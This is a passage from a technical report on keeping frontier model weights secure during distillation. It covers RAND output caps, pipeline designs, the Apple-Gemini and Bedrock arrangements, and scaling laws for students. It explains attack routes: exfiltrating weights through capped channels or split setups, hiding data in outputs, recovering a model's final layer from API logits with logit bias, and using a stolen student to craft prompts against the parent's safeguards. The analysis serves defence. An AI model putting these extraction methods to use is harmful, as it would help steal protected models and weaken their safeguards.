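No one seems to have published figures on how much these rules slow pruning. The main delay is probably the wait for reviews. If each code change takes one working day to review and a new recipe needs 40 changes, the reviews alone take eight weeks. Engineers also can no longer stop a failing run and inspect the layer that caused the problem. They would have to guess the cause, add an approved diagnostic and run the job again.

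To reduce the number of reviews, the team can debug its code on an open model with a similar architecture and submit it only when it works. The same basic recipe worked on Nemotron-4, Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1, so much of what a team learns on one model should carry over to others. Settings carry over less well. Liang and colleagues, for example, had to raise the weight on their resource penalty from 0.3 to 1 for the tightest memory budget. The review could approve a range for each setting, so that the team can vary it within that range without a new review.

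A team can also do a good deal of research with metrics alone. Muralidharan and colleagues tried nine ways of combining activations into an importance score, and the loss immediately after the cut ranged from 7.18 to 10.55. They chose between these methods, and between most of their other options, by comparing losses and benchmark scores, which a restricted job could return. With only those results, they would lose the chance to investigate why one method did better.

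The restrictions need not last for the whole project, either. After Bolt's 64 hours of compression, Nvidia retrained the model's vision components, fine-tuned it, merged several versions, ran reinforcement learning and reduced its numerical precision. Most of this work was on the student, so a team that is allowed to hold the student can do it with ordinary tools while the parent stays inside the boundary.

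### The teacher's parameters in the student

A pruned student's starting parameters all come from its teacher, while a student trained on text or probabilities gets none of them. Nvidia left the attention layers of both 2026 models at full size, and in Bolt it cut only the experts. Retraining then adjusts the parameters, so the finished student doesn't contain exact copies of the uncut parts, but the two networks remain closely related.

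Nemotron 3 Super has an extra component that uses the model's hidden states to predict several tokens ahead. When Bercovich and colleagues attached the parent's component, without retraining it, to the student, the student accepted about as many of its predictions as the parent did. The student's hidden states must therefore still mean much the same as the parent's.

A thief who stole such a student would get a working model that is also a partial, slightly altered copy of a more valuable one. The thief might be able to add the missing neurons and train the enlarged network on the parent's outputs, which should take less compute than starting from random weights. None of the Nvidia papers tests this. Access to the student might also help an attacker develop prompts that defeat the parent's safeguards, because the two models process text in similar ways.

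Stealing a nested student exposes more of the larger model than stealing a separately retrained one. The 12B model in Taghibakhshi and colleagues' file shares its parameters with the 30B model that contains it, so stealing it yields exact copies of about 40 per cent of the larger model's parameters. A company that wants to keep a student under weaker protection should extract it inside the security boundary, never export the combined file, and retrain the student separately before release so that its parameters no longer match the larger model's.

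## RAND's limits on output applied to a distillation run

A reviewed pruning job restricts what a distillation team can do with the teacher's weights. At SL4, the level meant to stop most state hackers, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast any data can leave the machines holding the weights. The limit works even if an attacker controls all the software on those machines, because software can't send data faster than the hardware allows. But it also slows everything the company wants to send out, including the outputs a student trains on.

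RAND (2024) suggests, as an example, limiting output to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, and adds that choosing the threshold needs more research. For a teacher with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each, the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), so this limit would allow 50 gigabytes (GB) a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. A cap twenty times looser would allow 1 TB a year, or about 32 kilobytes per second. The looser cap is too weak to recommend, but it is useful as a test because any run that exceeds it would also exceed RAND's.

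### How long five kinds of run would take

The calculation is short:

time in years = tokens × bytes per token / bytes allowed per year

The hypothetical teacher has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token.

| Data leaving | Assumed format | Size | At 1 TB a year | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distributions for 1 trillion tokens | 128,000 values of 1 byte per token | 128,000 TB | 128,000 years | 2.6 million years |
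| Top 100 for 1 trillion tokens | 100 entries of 4 bytes per token | 400 TB | 400 years | 8,000 years |
| Random samples for 1 trillion tokens | 12 entries of 3 bytes per token | 36 TB | 36 years | 720 years |
| Scores for 10 billion tokens of the student's text | 2 bytes per token | 20 GB | 7 days | 5 months |
| 800,000 texts written by the teacher | 5,000 tokens each, 17 bits per token | 8.5 GB | 3 days | 2 months |

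*Sparse Logit Sampling*, by Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung (2025), estimates that storing full distributions would take 128 petabytes. That implies one byte per probability, so using two bytes would double it. The figure of 3 bytes per sampled token also comes from the paper's storage format, which uses 17 bits for the token's number and 7 for how often it came up in 50 draws. The other formats are assumptions, and the last row is modelled on the dataset DeepSeek generated to train the smaller models distilled from R1.

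Data for fine-tuning fits easily under the looser cap and, with some waiting, under RAND's. Data for pre-training would take decades even under the looser cap, and better compression wouldn't make it practical. Anshumann and colleagues found that a student with 300 million parameters reached the same loss, 2.75, with an average of 5 different sampled tokens per position as with the full distribution. Without a teacher, the loss was 2.81. Storing 5 tokens instead of 12 would shrink the trillion-token dataset to 15 TB, which would still take 15 years under the looser cap and 300 under RAND's. That student trained on only 10 billion tokens, so a longer run might need more samples. Even one sampled token per position would take up 2.1 TB.

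On-policy distillation can be practical under the cap even though it needs a live teacher, because only outgoing data counts. The student's text can enter at full speed, and only the teacher's scores are slowed. Thinking Machines' teacher scored about 2,000 responses before each update. If each response had 5,000 tokens, the scores would total 20 megabytes, and sending them would take about 10 minutes per update under the looser cap or three and a half hours under RAND's. Over all 150 updates, that would add about 26 hours or 22 days. With the full-vocabulary loss that DeepSeek used for V4, a single update would send out 1.28 TB, which would take more than a year even under the looser cap.

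SL3 and SL5 limit output differently from SL4. At SL3, RAND doesn't cap the bytes that a certified function returns, but it wants a limit on how much inference anyone can run with the same credentials. Its example is 100 tokens per second. At that rate, generating the 800,000 texts would take 15 months, so a company would have to raise the limit for its own distillation job or give the job many credentials.

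RAND expects a limit of 100 tokens per second to make stealing the weights take months. The actual time depends on how much data is returned with each token. Plain text at that speed is about 210 bytes per second, so 1 TB would take about 150 years. If every token comes with a full set of one-byte logits, the output is 12.8 megabytes per second, and 1 TB would take 22 hours. A company that gives its distillation team logits should therefore set the limit in bytes.

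At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network by any route, on devices that can each hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a 1 TB teacher, the monthly limit is twelve times the volume that SL4's example permits, although several people have to approve each transfer and RAND expects transfers to be rare. The 8.5 GB of text would fit on a single 10 GB device, while the 36 TB of sampled probabilities would take 60 years to transfer at 50 GB a month.

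### Why a different percentage would not help

A company could respond by raising the cap until its distillation data fits. But a thief could use the same channel:

time to leak the weights = time to export the data × size of the weights / size of the data

Sending out 1 TB of weights would take 118 weeks at the rate that moves the 8.5 GB of text in a week, but only 10 days at the rate that moves the 36 TB of probabilities in a year. Thiergart and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that a protected model is much larger than the outputs crossing its boundary. Changing the percentage used to set the limit would not solve the problem in that case.

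Splitting the work between machines does not solve the problem either. RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and applies the limit to each setup. With 720 setups, a company could export the sampled probabilities in a year without any of them breaking the 5 per cent rule. But the copies are identical, so an attacker who controlled all 720 could take a different piece from each and assemble the teacher in 10 days. Controlling all the setups at once would be harder than controlling one, though perhaps not by much if they all run the same software.

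A thief may also need less than the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might already be dangerous. It therefore recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. RAND gives this advice for SL3, where it caps output for users who run their own code, but a thief can compress weights at any security level.

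For the hypothetical teacher, the effective size would be 100 GB. Under the looser cap, that much could leak in five weeks. If RAND's 5 per cent applied to the effective size, the allowance would fall to 5 GB a year. The text dataset would then take 20 months instead of two, and the scores would take four years. Whether fine-tuning data fits within the limit therefore depends heavily on how cautious the company is about compression.

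A distillation run fits more easily within the limit when the teacher is larger. A 10 TB teacher would have an allowance of 500 GB under the 5 per cent rule, while 800,000 texts take up 8.5 GB whichever model generates them. The limit is harder to meet when a student becomes the teacher for another distillation. A 70 GB student with the same protection would have an annual allowance of 3.5 GB, less than half the size of the texts.

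### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output. Some called it an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, which a company could adopt without significantly restricting legitimate use. Others thought it wouldn't stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND's summary doesn't include the reasoning behind either position.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for limiting how much data can leave the inference servers. Model weights are very large compared with most secrets, such as emails or source code. A company might therefore be able to set a limit that lets customers receive their answers but is too low for an attacker to get the weights out, even after taking over the servers completely. Such a limit is also relatively simple to enforce. The essay leaves open whether it would be feasible in practice, but notes that an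 attacker would need a substantial fraction of a server's upload bandwidth either way, and that much traffic should at least be easier to notice.

The two camps may have had different users in mind. RAND observes that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits per second. At that speed, 50 GB a year is enough for about 127 people reading day and night, so a cap that seems tiny next to the weights is ample for people who read their results on a screen. Reading speed doesn't limit a distillation run, because the student model can train on anything the teacher returns.

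Customer traffic can also exceed the cap. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, 50 GB a year covers about 64,000 answers a day, far too few for a popular chatbot. A company selling access to its largest model would need either a much looser limit or hundreds of separate setups. For customer traffic, the sceptics seem right about RAND's example figure, at least for a teacher of this size. Their case is weaker against capping a separate copy of the teacher that serves only the distillation team.

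RAND's own examples for SL3 suggest that the limit is hard to choose. Its cap of 1 per cent a year for users running their own code comes to 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND also describes a server limited to 400 kilobytes per hour, or 3.5 GB a year. But in the same passage it suggests giving researchers 1 GB a month each, with, for example, 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the model.

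The argument that output limits don't work is strongest for secrets smaller than the weights. In its later work on algorithmic insights, RAND warns that research ideas can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. A dataset of reasoning traces is larger than an idea but smaller than a weights file, and if a cap lets the distillation team export it in a few days, a thief can do the same. An attacker could also hide data in legitimate-looking outputs, and a cap can only limit how much they take that way.

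### What logits reveal about the weights

A cap on bytes is designed for a thief who copies the weights, but a thief can also calculate part of them from the teacher's ordinary outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models they could reach only through an interface.

They used the same last step, z = W h, that lets DeepSeek store V4's hidden states instead of its logits. The hidden vector h is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a hidden vector of just one number, and W = (2, 1, −1). When h is 3, the logits are (6, 3, −3), and when h is −1, they are (−2, −1, 1). All the logit vectors lie on the same line. Someone who sees only the logits can tell from two responses that the hidden size is 1 and that the entries of W are in the ratio 2 : 1 :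 −1.

They can't tell the scale, because a matrix of (4, 2, −2) with hidden values half as large would produce the same logits. In a real model, the uncertainty is a whole matrix G:

z = W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

An observer can recover W G but can't separate W from G. To find the hidden size, the observer collects logits for many random prompts and counts how many of the responses are not combinations of the others. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is its hidden size. The method came within one of the correct size for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

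OpenAI allowed the researchers to test five of its models. Its interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push different tokens into the top five, then corrected for it to reconstruct the full set of logits.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W, up to G |
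|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. These were small or ageing models even in 2024, but the mathematics applies to any model whose vocabulary is larger than its hidden vector.

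Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. The researchers suggest several defences, such as refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Removing log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can still work out the logits from how much bias each token needs to become the most likely one. An in-house distillation team doesn't need the bias setting, so it can be removed without hindering the team's work.

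A different defence makes the model look wider than it is by adding false dimensions to the last layer and filling them with small random values. The researchers made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. This defence could suit a distillation interface better than heavy noise, since the values can be small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently in 2024. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the layers before it aren't linear. They suggest a way to remove the uncertainty about G. Companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and of all the matrices that fit the logits, only one would consist entirely of values that such a format permits. Finding that matrix is a type of problem with no known efficient general solution, though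 particular cases might be easier.

If the hypothetical teacher's hidden vector has 16,384 entries, the exposed part, W, has 128,000 × 16,384 entries, or about 2.1 billion, which is 0.2 per cent of the teacher's trillion parameters. The output cap would not protect W. Recovering it takes at least 16,384 full sets of logits, which come to 2.1 GB at one byte per value and could be exported in 18 hours under the looser cap or 15 days under RAND's. Exporting only 12 sampled tokens per position would protect W better, for the same reason as Gemma 3's 256.

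A thief could learn the model's width from the recovered matrix, which would hint at its total size and perhaps help with later attacks. Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the matrix, and they leave open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation through the same interface. For a company protecting a logit interface, distillation looks like by far the larger risk, because a good student reproduces much of what the teacher can do, while 0.2 per cent of the weights is useless by itself.

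### Three designs for the pipeline

A company that caps its teacher's output can export only text, export compressed probabilities, or train the student inside the boundary and export only the trained model. The student in the table has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

| Design | What leaves | Size | What a thief outside the boundary could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export text | Answers and reasoning traces | 8.5 GB for 800,000 texts | The texts and the student |
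| Export compressed probabilities | 12 sampled tokens per position | 36 TB per trillion tokens | The probabilities and the student |
| Train inside | The finished student | 70 GB | The student |

Exporting text is the only one of the three options that works over the capped connection without special arrangements. It also fits most easily with RAND's other SL4 measures, under which the protected hardware runs audited code that "outputs only the model response". The company gives up distillation in pre-training. It also has to export the full reasoning traces, which makes the exported dataset the main thing to guard.

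Compressed probabilities can support pre-training, but at 36 TB they can't leave over the cable. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer above the bandwidth limit. A few large hard disks would be enough, but they could also hold 36 copies of the teacher, so the company would be relying on its inspection of the disks rather than on the limits of a cable. RAND's rule for SL5 avoids this by limiting each device to a hundredth of the weights' size, but the transfer would then need 3,600 devices. The dataset would still be exposed, and although it reveals almost nothing about the teacher's parameters, it can train other students.

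The disks could instead go to another weight enclave, where the student trains under the same protection as the teacher. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow a direct network connection between enclaves, and they confine each one to a single facility, so a company with two data centres might have to move the probabilities between them on disk. The probabilities would then be exposed only in transit.

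Training the student beside the teacher removes the bandwidth problem. The teacher can return full distributions or hidden states at every step, and the pruning jobs that need its weights can run in the same place. The company has to provide enough protected computers for the student's training as well as the teacher's inference. It also has to bring training software into the protected environment, where each new program gives an attacker another possible way in. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much other code. A company that trained its teacher under SL4 has already dealt with this, but the problem is new for one that moved a finished teacher into a protected setup.

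The finished student is also slow to export. At 70 GB, it is eight times larger than the text dataset, and would take 26 days to transfer under the looser cap or 17 months under RAND's. A one-off transfer is more sensible, since RAND's SL4 limit covers only continuous connections. At SL3, RAND already requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of a protected model, and a company could apply the same rule to exporting a student. After that, the student's protection depends on where the company puts it, as in the other two designs.

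A company can use different designs for different stages of the project. Pre-training is well suited to running inside the boundary because it needs the most data from the teacher and its code changes less often than the code for later stages. The company could then export the partly trained student and let the team fine-tune it on ordinary machines, using text and scores that the teacher sends through the capped connection. The text and scores in these examples total 28.5 GB, or about seven months of RAND's allowance.

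## Distillation by another organisation in Apple's Gemini deal and Amazon Bedrock

The three pipeline designs are for a company that owns both the teacher and the student. Apple, however, distils models for its phones and computers from Google's Gemini, reportedly with very broad access to it. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, can have a student distilled through its Bedrock service without handling either model's weights.

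### What Apple and Google have confirmed

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on 12 January 2026. According to the joint statement that Google (2026) posted, the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The statement does not mention distillation or access to weights. Daring Fireball (2026) noted that Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC.

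The claim that Apple has complete access to Gemini "in its own data center facilities" comes from a March column in the technology publication The Information, *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model*. According to the column, Apple can use Gemini to produce smaller models, including some that run on Apple devices. The column cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

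Other outlets relayed more of the column. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* describes the usual method, in which Gemini's answers and chains of thought become training data for a smaller model. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* adds that the smaller model can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. That would be hidden-state matching, which requires access to Gemini's activations. The column describes only what Apple could do, and nobody has shown that Apple did it.

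In June Apple's vice-president for AI, Amar Subramanya, told reporters that four of the company's five new models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). "Outputs" could mean text or logits, but the word doesn't suggest internal activations. Subramanya separately described the fifth model, AFM Cloud Pro, as having quality "similar to Gemini frontier models". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled all five, which goes further than his statement. It also attributes MacRumors' own summary, "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", to him.

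At the same event, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) also reported the remark. His statement rules out the standard commercial Gemini, but not a version that Google made or adapted for Apple.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
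| Gemini models and technology are the basis of Apple's new models | Both companies |
| Apple refined four models on Gemini's outputs | Apple |
| Apple has complete access to Gemini in "its own" data centres | The Information |
| Apple can distil Gemini into smaller models | The Information, citing one unnamed person; Apple's June account is consistent with it |
| Apple's students can imitate Gemini's internal computations | The Information, as relayed by 9to5Mac |
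| How Apple built AFM Cloud Pro | Neither company has explained this in detail |

### Whose data centres

Apple is the subject of the original sentence, so "its own" most naturally means Apple's data centres. But MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) rewrote the sentence with Google as the subject, which makes the data centres sound like Google's. Gruber (2026), of Daring Fireball, took the deal to mean that Apple may run "Gemini-based models" in its own data centres, but that phrase could refer to the student models. All three accounts depend on the same column, so they can't settle whose data centres were meant, and neither company has settled it.

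Apple's own description of the training is weak evidence in the other direction. Apple pre-trained the new models on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents out, so at least some of the work probably took place in Google's data centres. Apple could have used Gemini there without Google sending the weights anywhere. That would have been convenient, but it isn't evidence of what the contract permits.

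Where Gemini runs affects the security of its weights. If it runs in Apple's data centres, there is a copy of the weights on machines that Google doesn't operate, and Google depends on Apple's staff and monitoring to protect it. Any Apple staff who can copy the weights are in addition to the people at Google who can. If Gemini stays in Google's data centres, Google can keep the weights there and give Apple functions that return text, logits or even activations. A journalist might reasonably call that complete access too.

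The method that Apple has confirmed needs much less access. A sampling interface would be enough to refine a student on Gemini's text, as it was for the students of DeepSeek-R1. The public record does not show why Apple negotiated deeper access. Apple may have wanted it because it helps distillation, or to keep other methods available during the multi-year deal it was paying for.

### What Nvidia's confidential computing protects

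AFM Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable model, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple uses confidential computing there, with the stated purpose of protecting users' requests rather than Gemini's weights. (MacRumors calls the technology "ambiguous confidential compute", apparently a transcription error.)

Normally, whoever operates a server can read its memory. Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated environment that the operator's other software cannot read, and encrypts data as it moves between components. The hardware can also sign a record of what it is running, which is called remote attestation. Nvidia says other software can use this to check the state of the machine before releasing sensitive data to it. In Apple's system, a phone sends a request only if the server is running software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

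Apple does not rely on this technology alone. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists further protections against attackers with privileged access to the machines, including those who infer secrets from side channels such as timing. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Google Cloud contributes its own security chip and open-source host software.

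All of this protects Apple's users from the company that hosts the servers. The companies do not claim that it protects a teacher's weights during distillation, and the system they describe runs finished models.

A similar mechanism could in principle protect a teacher model. Google could send Apple Gemini's encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved code. Apple could then run Gemini in its own buildings without being able to read them. Nvidia says its technology supports training as well as inference, so the student could perhaps be trained in the same environment.

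Encrypted memory still does not restrict what an approved program returns, so a program that returns logits reveals the last layer's structure, and one that returns activations reveals more. The owner would also have to approve every change to the distillation code, which would slow researchers down much like the signed code in Thiergart and colleagues' weight enclaves.

### What Apple has published about the students

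According to Apple's overview of the five models, two of them run on users' devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. A phone's working memory can't hold the larger model, so the device keeps it in flash storage and loads a small set of components for each prompt.

The overview doesn't mention Gemini or distillation. It lists "synthetic data" among the training materials, which may include Gemini's outputs. It also says that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them, but not whether this foundation was Apple's or came from Gemini. If it came from Gemini, the students would have inherited parameters as well as behaviour, like Nvidia's pruned models.

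In its results, Apple mainly compares the new models with its old ones. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6 per cent of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 per cent. For the server model AFM 3 Cloud, the figures were 64.7 and 8.7 per cent. Overall satisfaction with text responses was roughly 10 per cent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud.

These are large gains, but Apple also changed the architectures and expanded pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The results don't show how much of Gemini's ability the students gained, because they include no comparison with Gemini or with the same model trained without Gemini's outputs. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks for later in summer 2026.

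### Ordering a student from Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models from several developers, gives the outside organisation much less. AWS introduced distillation there as a preview in 2024, and its *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes the procedure.

The customer chooses a teacher and a smaller student from a list, then uploads a file of prompts typical of the task. Bedrock runs the teacher on the prompts. It may also write similar prompts to get more varied answers, or use a few of the customer's question-and-answer pairs as examples of good responses. These additions can expand the dataset to up to 15,000 pairs. Bedrock divides the data into training and validation sets and fine-tunes the student on the training set. The service then hosts the finished model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now available in preview*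 (2024).

The customer can instead reuse answers the teacher has already given in the customer's product. If the customer has turned on logging, Bedrock can read the stored prompts and answers and train on them without running the teacher again. The teacher chosen for the job must be the model that produced those answers.

AWS's systems handle all the teacher's outputs. A customer who trains on logs already has the teacher's answers in its own storage. The guide contains no promise that a customer who supplies only prompts will get a copy of the generated answers, but that customer can put the same prompts to the teacher through Bedrock's ordinary interface. The procedure therefore hides the teacher's weights from the customer but does little to hide its outputs.

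AWS promises in the guide that only the customer can access the finished student, but in practice that access means using it on Bedrock. AWS documents how to run the student and copy it to another AWS region, but describes no way to download its weights. During the preview, customers had to buy reserved capacity from AWS before they could use the student.

AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* lists the current combinations:

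| Teacher | Available students |
|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | Nova Pro, Nova Lite, Nova Micro |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Nova Lite, Nova Micro |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Meta Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B |

Anthropic's models are no longer available for distillation on Bedrock. AWS gives no reason and no confirmed date for restoring them. The remaining teachers are far behind today's frontier. Anyone can obtain the Llama weights from Meta, so the Nova models are the only remaining test of whether the service can distil a model whose weights are secret.

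AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) that distilled models are up to 500 per cent faster and 75 per cent cheaper than the originals, with less than 2 per cent loss of accuracy for uses such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer questions. This suits a small student because it doesn't have to remember the facts. The accuracy figure comes from AWS, which sells the service, and it isn't evidence that a student keeps its teacher's general ability.

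### OpenAI is closing its comparable service

OpenAI built a similar service that let developers store a large model's answers, fine-tune a smaller model on them and evaluate the result with a tool called Evals, all within OpenAI's platform.

OpenAI is now withdrawing two of those parts, fine-tuning and Evals. Organisations that had never used fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and so have those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model since 2 July. The remaining customers can no longer create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Evals closes on 30 November 2026.

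Existing students last only as long as the models they were built on. For example, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and any fine-tuned version of it will stop working the same day. Customers can't move the student elsewhere, because OpenAI holds the weights.

### Separate teams in one company

On Bedrock, people can specify a student, supply its training prompts and use it without access to the teacher's weights. Inside a frontier company, the group that guards the teacher could run a similar service. The distillation team would submit prompts and settings and receive a student.

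The amount of data would not be an obstacle. If Bedrock's maximum of 15,000 answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 megabytes at 17 bits per token. Under RAND's example limit for SL4, applied to a 1-terabyte teacher, the answers could leave the boundary in less than six hours.

Distilling through Bedrock narrows the customer's choice of methods. Bedrock's documented procedure trains on the teacher's text alone, so the customer can't use the teacher's probabilities, have the teacher score the student's own attempts or build a student from part of the teacher's weights. The customer also can't design a new architecture, and AWS doesn't disclose some of its methods for generating data, which makes it harder to find out why a student performs poorly. Bedrock also limits the number of training examples, and DeepSeek used more than 50 times that maximum to train its small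 reasoning models.

Some of these limits come from the product rather than from the separation itself. An internal service could return the teacher's scores, as Thinking Machines' Tinker does, accept much larger datasets, and run pruning as a reviewed job. It could also let the team inspect the teacher's answers and export the finished student, both of which a distillation team needs more than a typical Bedrock customer does.

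The team would still depend on the group that runs the service. If that group withdrew a teacher, as happened with Claude on Bedrock, the team couldn't make new students from it. If the team kept its prompts and tests outside the service, it could at least start again with another teacher.

### Students on users' devices

Apple's arrangement also goes further than Bedrock in that Apple ships some of its student models to the public. AFM 3 Core Advanced is on many Macs, and Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that any script on those Macs can send it prompts with a short command. Because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, Simon opened no model files, left the Mac's system protections on and didn't try to extract the weights. His article therefore provides no evidence about how difficult extraction would be.

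A company should nevertheless assume that somebody will extract the weights. The device has to hold them in a usable form to run the model, and an attacker who owns the device can spend months on it. Encryption and secure hardware may make extraction difficult, but the attacker needs to succeed on only one of millions of devices. At an assumed 4 bits per parameter, the 20B model takes up 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

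An attacker who can't extract a model's weights can still train a student model on its outputs. The attacker can then run the student continuously on their own computer, where the company can't monitor requests or cut off access.

The company therefore has to decide before release how to protect the student, because an update can replace the student on customers' devices but can't recall a stolen copy. The company should test the student as if it were publishing the weights, by letting testers fine-tune it and remove any software filters around it. If the student has a dangerous ability, the company can retrain and retest it, or keep it on a server.

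Apple already divides its models in a way that would help. The small ones run on devices, while requests that need complex reasoning or the use of software tools go to AFM Cloud Pro. Apple attributes this division to computing resources and privacy, but the division also keeps the most capable student model off customers' hardware. The models on the devices are small, so their theft would probably hurt Apple's business more than it would endanger the public.

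Google also has a stake in what Apple ships, because anyone who extracts one of these students gets whatever it learned from Gemini, and possibly altered Gemini parameters if the common foundation came from Gemini. A contract for this kind of distillation should specify who tests each student and who can block its release. The same rule is useful inside a single company, where the team that wants to ship a student is rarely the one responsible for the teacher's security.

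## Experiments on which teacher capabilities and traits a student inherits

A company that puts a student on its customers' devices, as Apple does, needs to know what the student learned from its teacher. Benchmark scores cover only the skills someone chose to test. Controlled experiments can reveal more, because researchers can change one thing about the teacher, such as its quality or an odd habit, and measure how the student changes.

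### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford report what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. They used teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means a better model. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

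In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes. In another, they kept the students the same and varied the teachers' size and training. A teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small, long-trained teacher was as useful as a larger one with the same loss. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1 per cent:

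Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d·Lₒ))^(1/f)]^(−g·f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here Lₛ and Lₜ are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Lₒ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

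When the teacher is far better than the student could become by itself, the term in square brackets is close to 1. Improving the teacher then lowers the first term, Lₜ, but raises Lₜ^(−c). Suppose, for illustration, that c is 2 and the last factor is 3. A teacher with a loss of 3 gives a student with a loss of 3 + 3/9 = 3.33. Improving the teacher's loss to 2 lowers the student's to 2.75, but improving it further to 1.5 raises the student's to 2.83. If the student trains for longer and the last factor falls to 1, the teachers with losses of 2 and 1.5 give students with losses of 2.25 and 1.94, so the best teacher now produces the best student. Google DeepMind saw the same pattern with Gemma 3.

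Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. In every case Busbridge and colleagues measured, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, meaning the student copied better teachers less closely. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat size as a special case of a broader difference in how well the two models can learn.

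For a very small student, then, a company's frontier model may not be the best teacher. A mid-sized model could do as well, which would keep the most sensitive weights out of the pipeline. The experiments stop at 12.6 billion parameters and cover only pre-training, so a company would have to check this on its own models.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always matches distillation if the student gets enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only when data or compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Frontier companies easily meet the condition about the teacher. The result also implies that distillation doesn't raise the limit on what a model of a given size can learn, so whether a model was distilled is a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

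### What the loss leaves out

The formula predicts a student's average loss over ordinary text, very little of which concerns dangerous subjects. If one token in 100,000 concerns such a subject, and one student's loss on those tokens is 2 nats higher than another's, the difference adds only 0.00002 nats to its average loss. At a loss of 2.3 nats, the formula's 1 per cent error is 0.023 nats, more than a thousand times as large. Two students with the same predicted loss could therefore differ greatly in their knowledge of the dangerous subject.

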